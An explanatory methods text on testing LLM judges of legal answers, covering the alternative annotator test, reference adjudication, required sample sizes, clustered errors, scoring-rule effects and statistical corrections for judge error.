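If lawyers disagree with each other more than an LLM judge disagrees with them, the judge could arguably replace one of them. The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed in 2025, puts this idea into practice. With three experts, it works as follows:

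1. Set one expert aside.
2. For each answer, average the marks of the other two.
3. See whose mark is closer to that average, the judge's or the excluded expert's. The closer one wins.
4. Test whether the judge wins significantly more often than the expert.
5. Repeat this for the other two experts.

The *winning rate* is the share of experts against whom the judge succeeds, and 0.5 is enough to pass. Researchers can add a margin that lets the judge pass with fewer wins, but Fan and colleagues used none. Their judge combined GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 by taking the lowest of the three marks:

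| Expert set aside | Judge closer | Expert closer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 | 14 |
| Expert 2 | 34 | 16 |
| Expert 3 | 37 | 13 |

All three differences are statistically significant, so the winning rate is 1.00.

To see how good this is, imagine a judge that always gives the mark a very large panel of such experts would average. Suppose that each real expert's mark differs from this by an independent, bell-shaped error, and that the errors are equally large for all three. Let e be the excluded expert's error and m the average error of the other two. The judge is closer to the other two experts' average whenever m² < (e − m)², which simplifies to e(e − 2m) > 0. Ignoring ties, the probability of this is:

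1/2 + arcsin(1/√3)/π ≈ 0.70

The judge in LEXam won 68% to 74% of the time, about as often as this ideal judge would, which is impressive for a combination of older models. An individual expert does worse because a single mark contains all of that person's error.

However, the test only measures how well the judge predicts the experts' opinions. Suppose three lawyers mark the letter refusing Ana, and all of them overlook the late-benefit clause. They give it 6, 9 and 9 out of 10, and the LLM judge gives it 8. Whichever lawyer is set aside, the judge's mark is closer than that lawyer's to the average of the other two. The judge therefore wins all three comparisons, even though it gave a high mark to a letter that wrongly refuses her. Comparing the letter with the rule reference would reveal the mistake.

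Someone who tries many judges on the same 50 answers may also find one that passes partly by luck. Fan and colleagues tested several judges and combinations of judges, and suggest that others can use any that passes. It would be safer to check that the chosen judge also passes on new answers.

An LLM judge that passes on one kind of answer may also fail on another. In *BenGER*, five reviewers graded German case solutions without knowing who wrote them, and the person who set each task also graded them. With the task-setter's grades as the standard, GPT-5.4 mini had a winning rate of 0.60 on solutions written by people, some with AI assistance, and 0.00 on solutions written by language models. All six judges in the study had a lower rate on the model-written solutions. The rate on those solutions matters more because LLM judges mostly grade answers from language models.

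However, language models wrote only 15 of the 45 solutions, and three reviewers graded each one, so reviewers graded about nine of them each on average. With so few, even a good judge would rarely get a statistically significant win on the test. But the judge's correlation with the reviewers' marks was also lower on these solutions (0.64, compared with 0.76), so the small sample probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Even the 0.60 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.95.

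The alternative annotator test is most useful for questions that a rule can't settle, such as how well an answer is argued. When a rule settles the verdict, a designer can compare the LLM judge with the reference directly.

### When people and program disagree

The people who check a reference will disagree with it in some cases, and the remedy depends on the cause. To find the cause, two readers should work through each case before they see the program's output. They should record the value of each condition, their verdict and the clauses they relied on, choosing the clauses from a fixed list. Then:

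1. Compare the conditions. If a reader's value differs from the one in the case data, go back to the documents and correct whichever is wrong. If the documents support both values, rewrite the description or treat the condition as open.
2. Run the program on the reader's values. If the verdicts now match, the dispute was only about the facts.
3. If they still differ, compare the clauses. If the reader used a clause that the program lacks, ask a lawyer whether it applies. If it does, fix the encoding and rerun every case.
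4. If the clauses are the same, check whether the reader misapplied one. If so, correct the reader's label.
5. If the reader and the encoder understood a clause differently, ask a lawyer whether the text, a binding decision or official guidance requires one reading. If so, correct the label or the encoding. If more than one reading is defensible, record the verdict for each. If nobody can say which readings are acceptable, mark the case unsettled.

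The relocation rule could produce all of these disputes:

| Dispute | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reader gives Ana's tenancy as 11 months, the program as 24 | Reader used the wrong start date | Correct the reader's value |
| The reader refuses Ana because she owes three months' rent | Reader overlooked the late-benefit clause | Correct the label |
| The program refuses Ana, the reader does not | Encoder left out the late-benefit clause | Fix the encoding and rerun every case |
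| The reader refuses a tenant who missed one payment five months ago, the program does not | "Two months" could mean the amount owed or the age of the debt | Look for guidance, otherwise record both verdicts |
| Readers disagree about a tenant whose building a bank repossessed | No source says whether the landlord ended the tenancy | Mark the case unsettled |

Shah and colleagues dropped 18 disputed cases from their set of 60. They couldn't simply change the labels, because they had built the faulty answers from the original key. But the rule functions that missed a second clause in those cases could also have missed one in others. Repairing the functions and generating new cases would have taken longer, but it would have kept the cases in which a second clause matters. Those may well be the hardest cases for an LLM judge, so a test without them could overstate its accuracy.

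The person who built the reference shouldn't make the final decision on whether it is correct. In the solar study, the adjudicator had led the pipeline that produced the first labels. The adjudicator didn't see the answer key, which reduced the risk of bias, but someone who helped build a system can still make the same assumptions when checking it. Shah and colleagues had planned for the two readers to discuss their disagreements before adjudication, but dropped the meeting to save time. It could have resolved the differences in notation and left fewer disputes for the adjudicator.

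The designer should finish adjudicating before seeing any LLM judge's verdicts, as with sorting the cases, and should publish the readers' original labels alongside the final ones. The final labels alone can't show how hard the cases were, because they don't record where the readers disagreed. If a judge's output later gives convincing evidence that the reference is wrong, the designer can correct it but should then rescore every judge.

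Cases where everyone agrees need some checking too, because the readers and the program may have missed the same clause. A lawyer who wasn't involved in the encoding could review a random sample of them. If the lawyer checks 60 and finds no mistakes, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the agreed cases are wrong by that lawyer's reading.

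## How many cases a ranking of judges or models needs

Even with a flawless reference, a test can rank two LLM judges in the wrong order, because each judge's score depends partly on which cases happen to be in the test. Luck matters more when there are fewer cases. The same is true when a benchmark ranks assistants using an LLM judge's grades.

### Two judges, twenty cases each

Suppose one LLM judge gives the correct verdict on 80% of all the relocation cases a designer could write, and another on 70%. The designer tests each of them on its own set of 20 cases. For a judge with true accuracy p, the score on n independent cases has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two separate scores add up, so the standard error of the difference, which is how far it typically strays from the true gap, is:

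√(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.7 × 0.3/20) = √0.0185 = 0.136

That is 13.6 points, more than the 10-point gap the designer wants to measure. The worse judge leads in about 18% of tests and ties in another 11%, figures found by adding up the probabilities of the score pairs that produce each result.

By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if equally good judges would produce one that large in at most 5% of tests. The threshold is about 1.96 standard errors, or 27 points here. Only about one test in nine would reach it, and those tests would show a gap nearly three times the real one or more.

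The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that exists. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, where the 0.84 puts 80% of tests past the threshold. Solving for the number of cases gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.10² ≈ 290

Each judge therefore needs about 290 cases. Smaller gaps need far more, about 1,090 cases per judge to tell 80% from 75% and about 6,500 to tell 80% from 78%. A rule reference makes samples this large more realistic because each extra reference verdict takes almost no work once the encoding is right, although someone still has to check the descriptions.

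Small tests also need the right kind of error bar. The common formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the scores following a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this usually understates the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval is a simple alternative for percentages:

| Correct verdicts | Common formula | Wilson interval |
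|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The common formula shows zero uncertainty for a judge with a perfect score. The exact interval for the 11 forbidden writes avoids this mistake.

### The same cases for both judges

Giving both judges the same cases removes the risk that one of them gets an easier set. Suppose they get 16 and 14 of the same 20 cases right:

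| | Second judge right | Second judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First judge right | 12 | 4 |
| First judge wrong | 2 | 2 |

The 14 cases that both got right or both got wrong don't favour either judge. The other six split 4 to 2. If the judges were equally good, each of those six cases would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 2, in either direction, would be:

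2 × (15 + 6 + 1)/64 = 0.69

(There are 15, 6 and 1 ways to get four, five and six heads in six tosses.) A result like this is therefore very weak evidence that the first judge is better. With six such cases, only a 6–0 split would be significant, at p = 0.03.

If, in the long run, the first judge were right and the second wrong on 20% of cases, and the reverse were true on 10%, about 230 shared cases would give 80% power to detect the difference. Testing each judge on a separate set would take 580 cases in total. If the judges made mostly the same mistakes, and those shares were 12% and 2%, a little over 100 shared cases would be enough. The designer can run a small pilot to estimate how often the judges differ before deciding how many cases to write.

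Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of paired comparison and gives a formula that also covers scores that vary between runs. In one example, detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power requires 969 questions. In another, running 198 questions ten times each instead of once reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

The second example assumes that a judge's answers vary a lot from run to run. But many LLM judges repeat the same verdict more than 98% of the time, so rerunning them adds very little. Ten runs on 20 cases also aren't equivalent to 200 separate cases, because a judge that misreads Ana's case will probably misread it every time.

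### Many verdicts from few cases

The formulas so far treat verdicts as independent. Verdicts on several answers to the same case are not independent, since a judge that overlooks the late-benefit clause may misgrade every answer about Ana. Verdicts on cases from the same statute can also be related, because misreading one definition affects every case that uses it.

Statisticians call such groups *clusters*. If each cluster has m verdicts, and ρ is the correlation between any two verdicts in the same cluster being right, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

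design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the designer with two judges gets 290 verdicts from each by using ten answers on each of 29 cases, with separate cases for each judge. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 290 verdicts are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. The power to detect the 10-point gap falls from 80% to about 22%.

The effect can be large in real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and Miller found that grouping the questions by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error was only 1.10 times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the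 correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

A designer can allow for clusters by resampling whole groups, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Group the cases that could cause the same mistake, such as those with the same facts, story template, source document or statute.
2. Draw groups at random until there are as many as in the original test. Return each group after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
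3. Keep all the verdicts in each group drawn, for both judges, and recalculate the gap and the ranking.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval, and the share of draws that reverse the order shows how fragile the ranking is.

If each statute supplies several cases and each case has several answers, drawing whole statutes takes care of both kinds of dependence.

The method is less reliable with few groups, though. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on benchmarks including GSM-Symbolic, which has many versions of each school maths problem with different names and numbers, much like relocation stories generated from a template. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points on ten versions of each of ten templates. The 95% intervals from resampling those ten templates contained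 the true score only 85% of the time.

The results were worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. With tasks from two projects, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With tasks from one project they never did, because there were no other projects to resample. A test built on one statute has the same limit. Ten thousand relocation cases can measure a judge's accuracy on the relocation rule very precisely, but the variation among them can't show how much its accuracy would change on a tax statute.

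Qiu proposes estimating ρ from a pilot or from earlier results on other sources, then multiplying the ordinary error bar by the square root of the design effect. For ordinary accuracy scores, the wider intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time when the problems came from few sources. ρ has to be estimated from similar material, because it was about 0.74 for versions of the same maths problem but only about 0.03 for tasks from the same software project.

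### Nearly 3,000 comparisons on 40 questions

The largest comparison of law professors' and language models' answers has this structure. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited sixteen professors who teach contract law from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions that students might ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40 of them. Each professor answered ten, and two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 comparisons, and the AI answers beat the professors' answers 75.3% of the time.

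Salinas and colleagues calculated Wilson intervals for the win rates as if each comparison were independent. But the 2,918 comparisons covered only 40 questions, about 73 comparisons each, and 754 distinct pairs of answers. If all the comparisons were independent, the margin of error on the win rate would be about 1.6 points, or slightly more because some comparisons were between the two AI systems. If every comparison on a question carried the same information, the effective sample would be 40 observations and the margin about 13 points.

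The right margin is somewhere in between, and even 13 points would leave the win rate well above 50%. Every professor preferred the AI answers more often than not, and the lowest rate was 56%. So the main result looks solid for questions like these.

The more detailed results are less certain. Salinas and colleagues report that Gemini was significantly better than NotebookLM, but this test also uses the comparison as the unit of analysis and doesn't group comparisons by question. They found no significant differences between types of question, but only two of the 40 questions contained a false premise. Having more professors compare answers to those two questions wouldn't show how well the systems handle false premises in general.

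To rank more systems, Salinas and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick as an LLM judge for 42,652 further comparisons, after finding that it matched the professors' majority choices about as often as the most typical professor did. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every AI system beat the professors' average. Each system wrote four answers to each of the same 40 questions. Pairing more of these answers would narrow the reported intervals without adding any questions. Salinas and colleagues are cautious about the exact order of closely ranked systems, and resampling the 40 questions would show which ranks are stable.

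### When the scoring rule changes the ranking

More cases help only if luck is the problem. A ranking can also change because the scoring rule does. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, presents IndiaFinBench, a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, and scores the same answers from twelve models in two ways. One is string matching, which compares the text and numbers of an answer with a reference answer. The other uses the verdicts of a small LLM judge, phi4-mini, except on yes-or-no questions about whether two passages contradict each other. These are some of the results:

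| Model | String matching | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1st) | 89.7% (9th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% (3rd) | 88.7% (10th) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8% (6th) | 87.2% (12th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10th) | 94.8% (1st) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.1% (12th) | 92.4% (7th, tied) |

The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.273, with p = 0.39. Twelve models are too few to show that the orders are really opposed. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.7 to 0.4, which is consistent with weak agreement but not with strong agreement.

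Both luck and the scoring rule affect these ranks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.7 points higher under the judge than under string matching, on the same answers. The 95% interval for its string-matching score is only 71.7% to 80.0%, so the rise must come mainly from the rule. But the judge's scores for all twelve models lie within 7.6 points of each other, so a different set of questions could easily move a model from ninth to sixth.

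A researcher can separate the two causes by randomly splitting the questions into halves, keeping questions from the same document together, and ranking the models in each half under each scoring rule. If each rule gives similar rankings in both halves but the two rules disagree, the disagreement comes from the scoring rule. If the same rule gives different rankings in the two halves, the test has too few questions. Repeating the split many times keeps the conclusion from depending on one chance division.

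Test settings can also change a ranking. Pall reran eleven of the models with the same limit on answer length. Ten of the scores moved by at most 4.2 points, but DeepSeek's rose by 10.6.

Neither ranking is fully reliable. String matching can reject "19,000 crore" because the reference answer is "Rs. 19,000 crore". That is fair only if the answers go to software that needs the exact format. The judge is also a weak standard. Pall checked by hand 174 answers on which phi4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed, and sided with phi4-mini in only 43% of them. For questions about amounts and dates, a fixed answer field checked by a program would avoid both problems.

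IndiaFinBench also shows why a test can be effectively smaller than its number of questions suggests. Under string matching, all twelve models answered the same 143 questions correctly and the same five incorrectly, so 148 of the 406 questions separate no models. If k models answer a question correctly, it separates k × (12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs. The average question separates 22.9% of them, so a typical pair of models differs on about 93 questions. For the gap between the two to be statistically significant, one model has to be right on about 56 of those 93 and the other on about 37, a difference of 19 questions or 4.7 percentage points.

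The 148 questions can't help rank these twelve models, but they help measure the models' accuracy, and a weaker model might fail some of them.

The questions come from only 34 documents, and one document supplied 63 of the questions. When Pall resampled questions individually, 36 of the 66 pairs differed significantly. Resampling groups of linked documents instead reduced this to 29, as eight pairs lost significance and one gained it.

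### Judges that agree on a ranking

On two other legal benchmarks, LLM judges agree almost perfectly on how models rank. On *Magis-Bench*, where four judges ranked 23 models, removing any one judge moved no model by more than two places. On *LexRubric*, three alternative judges each put 98.7% to 99.4% of model pairs in the same order as the main judge.

Much of this agreement comes from how different the models are. Average scores on *Magis-Bench* range from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10, and any sensible judge will rank the strongest models above the weakest. For the seven models ranked 9th to 15th, whose averages are between 4.00 and 4.41, the judges' concordance calculated from the published scores is only 0.54. It is 0.98 for all 23 models, and random rankings would average 0.25. The narrow range of the students' ratings in the human-rights study lowered agreement in the same way.

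*LexRubric* ranks 18 models, and four of them score below 18% while the rest score above 56%. Those four appear in 62 of the 153 pairs, so about 40% of comparisons are very easy. The researchers flagged questions on which a smaller Qwen3 model outscored a larger one, or on which the scores hardly differed. They tried to repair the rubrics for these questions and dropped the ones that still separated the models poorly. This may well have improved the rubrics, but it also makes high agreement between judges more likely.

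Three legal experts graded answers from six of the models and agreed with the main judge less often than the other judges did. On average, the experts' rankings matched the main judge's on 90% of pairs of models, compared with 99% for the other judges. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the six models didn't include the four very weak ones. On individual rubric items, the experts agreed with the main judge 79% of the time, a kappa of 0.589.

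Judges that share an error can agree perfectly on a wrong ranking. Suppose two assistants answer 100 tenants, 20 of whom qualify only through the late-benefit clause. The first assistant applies the whole rule and is right for all 100, while the second ignores the clause and is right for 80. Four LLM judges that all overlook the clause will reject the first assistant's correct answers to those 20 tenants and accept the second's wrong ones, so each judge gives the first assistant 80% and the second 100%. The judges' concordance is 1 even though their ranking is backwards, and testing more tenants would only make the ranking look more certain.

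LLM judges could share such errors because they learned from similar text or because they all received the same faulty rubric. They may also favor the same kinds of writing. Karp and colleagues found that GPT-4o's feedback on the Polish exam scripts focused on surface features and that it gave their logical flow far higher marks than the committee did. *Magis-Bench* acknowledges that its judges may reward length or formality, and proposes having people check a sample.

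### When a rank means nothing

*LexRubric* tests whether the gaps between the models it ranks are larger than chance would explain. Kimi K2.6 came first, 0.09 points ahead of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview (95% interval −1.06 to 1.25, p = 0.873). On 117 hard questions, Qwen led by 2.4 points. If the gap varies from question to question about as much as in the full set, the margin of error for this subset is about 2.7 points, so chance could explain this lead too.

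Rankings on smaller subsets are even less reliable. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked tenth on all 176 exam questions but first on the hard ones. *LexRubric* interprets this as a sign of robustness on that kind of task, but the published averages imply that the hard set contains only about 14 exam questions.

The leaders on Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard, which compares 149 models, are even closer together. On 1 October 2026, the top of the table looked like this:

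| Rank | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 88.56% |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 5 | 86.97% |
| 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.97% |

Suppose that for any two of these models, exactly one is right on 5% of the questions, and that the questions are independent. Detecting the 0.05-point gap between first and second place with 80% power would then take about 1.6 million questions. Detecting the gap between first and third would take about 58,000, and between first and ninth about 1,600. Someone choosing a model for legal work should treat the top three as tied and decide by price or speed. The eighth and ninth models are ranked separately, though their scores are the same to two decimal places.

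With so many models, some differences will look significant by chance. 149 models form 11,026 pairs, and a 5% test would flag about 550 of them even if all the models were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, can correct for this with Holm's method. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. On *LexRubric*, 141 of the 153 pairs passed, so its ranking is informative overall, although first place is not.

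A simpler check is to count how few questions need to be deleted to erase a model's lead. If each question is worth one point, deleting as many questions as the model leads by can produce a tie. On IndiaFinBench, GPT-OSS 120B is one question ahead of GPT-OSS 20B, and Llama 3.3 70B is two ahead of Llama 4 Scout. Deleting a whole document or statute at a time is a harder test and can show whether a model's rank depends on one source.

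### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes a ranking of LLM judges, or of models that an LLM judge has graded, should report:

- the number of verdicts, cases, and statutes or source documents, and how many cases the largest source supplies
- the smallest gap the test could detect with 80% power, calculated before the test
- each score with an interval that suits the sample size and allows for clusters
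- for each important pair, how many shared cases only the first got right and how many only the second did, with the p-value
- the number of pairs compared and the correction for multiple comparisons
- how often verdicts change between runs, with repeated runs averaged within each case and not counted as new cases
- the ranking under each reasonable scoring rule, with the same settings for every model
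- a range of ranks for each judge or model, from resampling whole cases or sources
- agreement with the rule reference, separately from agreement between judges
- every verdict, with labels for its case and source, so that other people can repeat the calculations

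## Carrying results over to cases the rules do not cover

A rule reference can't grade the letter sent to a tenant whose building a bank repossessed, because no source establishes whether the landlord ended that tenancy. An LLM judge will still grade it. Designers often anchor a judge in the hope that they can measure its errors on settled cases, where the program has the right verdict, and use those errors to correct its scores on open ones. An answer to an open case is "correct" if qualified lawyers would accept it.

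### Deriving the correction

Let p be the true share of an assistant's answers that are correct and q the share that the judge passes. The judge passes a share t of the correct answers and rejects a share s of the wrong ones, so it lets through 1 − s of the wrong ones. Adding up everything it passes gives:

q = t × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p) = (t + s − 1) × p + 1 − s

Solving for p gives the same correction formula as before, in new letters:

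p = (q + s − 1) / (t + s − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for LLM judges.

Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones on settled cases, then passes 80% of the answers to open cases. Corrected for the judge's error rates, the share of open-case answers that are correct is (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 73%.

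But wrong answers to open questions may be harder to spot. If the judge rejects only 40% of them, the true share of correct answers is 0.20/0.35, or 57%. The judge passes 80% of the answers either way, so we can't tell from its verdicts which figure is right. The estimate can also be too low. If the judge still rejects 60% of wrong answers but passes only 85% of correct ones, the true share is 89%.

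The formula doesn't help when the judge never objects or when it always refuses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. When q is 100%, the corrected share of good answers is at least 100%, whatever the error rates are.

Even a good correction fixes only a judge's average error, so individual results can still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) adjusted judges' essay scores using essays that people had already marked. At one pass mark, the most severe of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After an adjustment based on 100 marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

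### What has to stay the same

The correction requires the judge to have the same two rates, t and s, on settled and open cases, but the share of correct answers can differ between them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that if the rates are the same, the formula stays unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, while several rival methods don't. The paper defends the assumption by arguing that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt throughout, but acknowledges that the length, style or type of the material could change the error rates.

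A wrong answer to a settled case contradicts the rule. Because no rule decides an open case, a wrong answer there may instead misstate the competing readings or argue badly for one of them. A judge can be good at spotting the first kind of mistake and poor at spotting the second. The judges on RGDT-Bench, for example, missed most of the incomplete reasoning behind correct answers.

More settled cases don't help with this. When the judge's rates are measured on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the margin of error on the 73% is about 7 points. With 10,000 of each, which a rule reference could supply, it is 0.7 points. If the true share is 57%, the larger sample only narrows the margin around the wrong figure.

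*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how much the rates can vary between subjects and between the models being graded. It measures a judge's quality by the denominator of the formula, t + s − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded Gemma 3's answers, its quality was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology. When it graded Qwen 2.5's biology answers, its quality was 0.38. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in biology, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind.

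The most direct work on moving a correction between tasks concerns a judge's stated probabilities. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked judges how likely each answer was to be correct, fitted an adjustment on one of eight tasks and applied it to another. They prove that no method can guarantee accurate probabilities on a new task from unlabelled examples alone without assumptions about how the right answers relate to the method's inputs. Their proof uses the fact that two sets of cases can have identical texts and judge scores but different right answers. Any method must treat both sets the same way, so it will be wrong on at least one.

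Across 1,176 transfers, they also found that the difference in accuracy between two tasks only weakly predicted whether the adjustment would fail. Most of their judges were small open models, none of the tasks was legal, and each task had only 40 items, but these limitations don't affect the proof.

### From exams to real cases

The closest test in law compares exam questions with real disputes. *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 861 exam questions from four countries and 276 prompts based on 56 Chinese court judgments. Each real-case prompt describes a dispute and asks the model to argue for or against the court's treatment of one issue. In one medical case, the model must defend the court's refusal to order a second expert appraisal.

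GPT-5.5 graded answers from 28 models. For exams, it compared each answer with a reference answer. For real cases, it scored the relevance of the citations, compliance with the prompt's limits and the validity of the argument. Reviewers also graded all 28 models' answers to 80 exam questions, and two practising lawyers graded their answers to ten of the real-case prompts:

| Correlation between automatic and human scores | Exams | Real cases |
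|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 0.910 | 0.312 |
| Models' average scores | 0.948 | 0.703 |
| Models' ranks | 0.963 | 0.459 |

Someone who validated the judge on exams would have expected it to grade real cases well. Disagreement between the lawyers can't explain the drop in the models' averages. The two lawyers' averages correlated at 0.841, so a perfect judge could reach a correlation of about 0.96 with the two combined.

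Ten prompts is a very small sample, though. They produced 280 graded answers, but if one prompt is unusual, all 28 answers to it are affected. The benchmark covers seven areas of law, and several of them probably have one prompt or none in the sample. A rough 95% interval for the rank correlation of 0.459 runs from 0.1 to 0.7, even without counting the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The result is good evidence that the judge's agreement with people fell, but not of how much it fell or in which kinds of case.

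Some of the judge's errors seem to average out. Its average scores on all 276 prompts correlate with the lawyers' scores on the ten at about 0.81 (calculated from the published table), compared with 0.703 on the ten prompts alone. Without one very weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, the 0.81 correlation falls to about 0.60.

Other errors depend on which model wrote the answer. On the ten prompts, the judge gave GPT-5.4 Mini 91.7 points and Gemini 3 Flash 70.8, while the lawyers gave them 76.7 and 82.5. Subtracting the same number of points from both scores would not correct the ranking. The judge is from the same model family as GPT-5.4 Mini, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favour a familiar style.

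The judge's scores also depended on the rubric. On 200 of the answers, its average was 76.8 under the first rubric, 56.3 under a stricter one and 71.3 under the final one. One of the lawyers gave the same answers an average of 75.5, and the researchers used that lawyer's scores and comments to settle on the final rubric. Without any lawyers' scores, they would have had little basis for choosing between rubrics whose averages differed by as much as 20 points.

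LegalScope isn't a clean test of carrying results over from settled to open cases, because the exams and the real cases also differ in country, language and marking scheme, and the exam reviewers worked from the same reference answers as the judge. Han and colleagues did not try to correct the real-case scores with error rates from the exams, but a reanalysis that did so would be useful.

### Prediction-powered inference

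The alternative is to have lawyers grade some of the open cases. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a small number of their grades with a large number of verdicts from the LLM judge. It measures how far off the judge is on the answers the lawyers graded and subtracts that error from the judge's score on the rest.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of several thousand answers to open cases, and lawyers grade a random 100 of them. The judge passes 83 of the 100, but the lawyers accept only 59. The judge's pass rate on the sample is therefore 24 points too high, so the estimate for all the answers is 80 − 24, or 56%. The judge's verdicts are still useful because they show that the sample was slightly easier than the rest, which is why the estimate is below the lawyers' 59%.

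*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves that its method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the predictions' accuracy. However, the labelled answers have to come from the same population as the unlabelled ones, so answers from settled cases can't be used instead. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reusing labels from elsewhere requires a weight that turns the method back into the correction formula. The method then depends on the same assumption as that formula.

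A poor judge can make the basic method less precise than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore chooses how much weight to give the judge, and gives a useless judge almost none. With 100 labels from lawyers and no judge, the margin of error is 9.7 points. Adding verdicts from the judge that rejects 40% of wrong answers to open questions, with the best weight, reduces it to 8.7 points.

### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

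The small gain is no accident. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weight, each label is worth

1 / (1 − r²)

labels without a judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For the judge above, r² is 0.19, so 100 labels do the work of about 123.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no unbiased method can do better than this formula when each answer is either right or wrong and the labelled answers are a random sample. They also prove that r² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers it grades. In that case, using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most half.

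If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer is also right 90% of the time but saves lawyers no labeling. A much better judge with the same accuracy might catch every wrong answer but reject an equal number of correct ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, so lawyers still have to check which ones. The squared correlation (r²) between this judge's verdicts and the answers' actual correctness is 0.44, so 100 labels combined with its verdicts estimate the assistant's accuracy about as precisely as 180 labels alone.

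In practice, the savings in labels were usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested the leading models of 2024 as judges on general knowledge questions and chatbot comparisons. Using a judge made each label worth more than two only when the model being graded was far weaker than the judge. Newer judges are better, but the models they grade have improved too. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model it grades could make each label worth up to ten. LegalScope gives no evidence that judging is that much easier than answering for open legal questions.

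### What a cheap rule reference changes

The limit hardly matters for settled cases. A program can label them with almost no effort, so halving the number of labels saves little, and the program can often grade the decision itself.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tests whether it is better to use a fixed number of human labels to measure a judge's errors or to grade the assistant directly. Grading directly was better for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' preferences between chatbot answers. If a program supplies the labels for measuring errors, using the judge could easily be better, provided its error rates carry over to cases the rules do not cover.

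The program gives no verdicts on open cases, so the limit applies in full there. It helps mainly by letting lawyers stop grading settled cases. Suppose 70% of cases are settled, and the assistant is right on 80% of those and 57% of the open ones. If lawyers grade 100 answers drawn from all the cases, the margin of error on overall accuracy is 8.7 points. If they grade 100 answers to open cases and the program grades the settled ones, the margin falls to 2.9 points. Without the program, lawyers would need to grade about 900 answers to match that. Adding the LLM judge as well reduces the margin only to 2.6 points.

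This is a simple case of stratified sampling, in which the evaluator makes a separate estimate for each group and then combines the estimates. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) shows how to apply this to LLM judges by measuring the judge's bias in each group and choosing how many labels each group should get.

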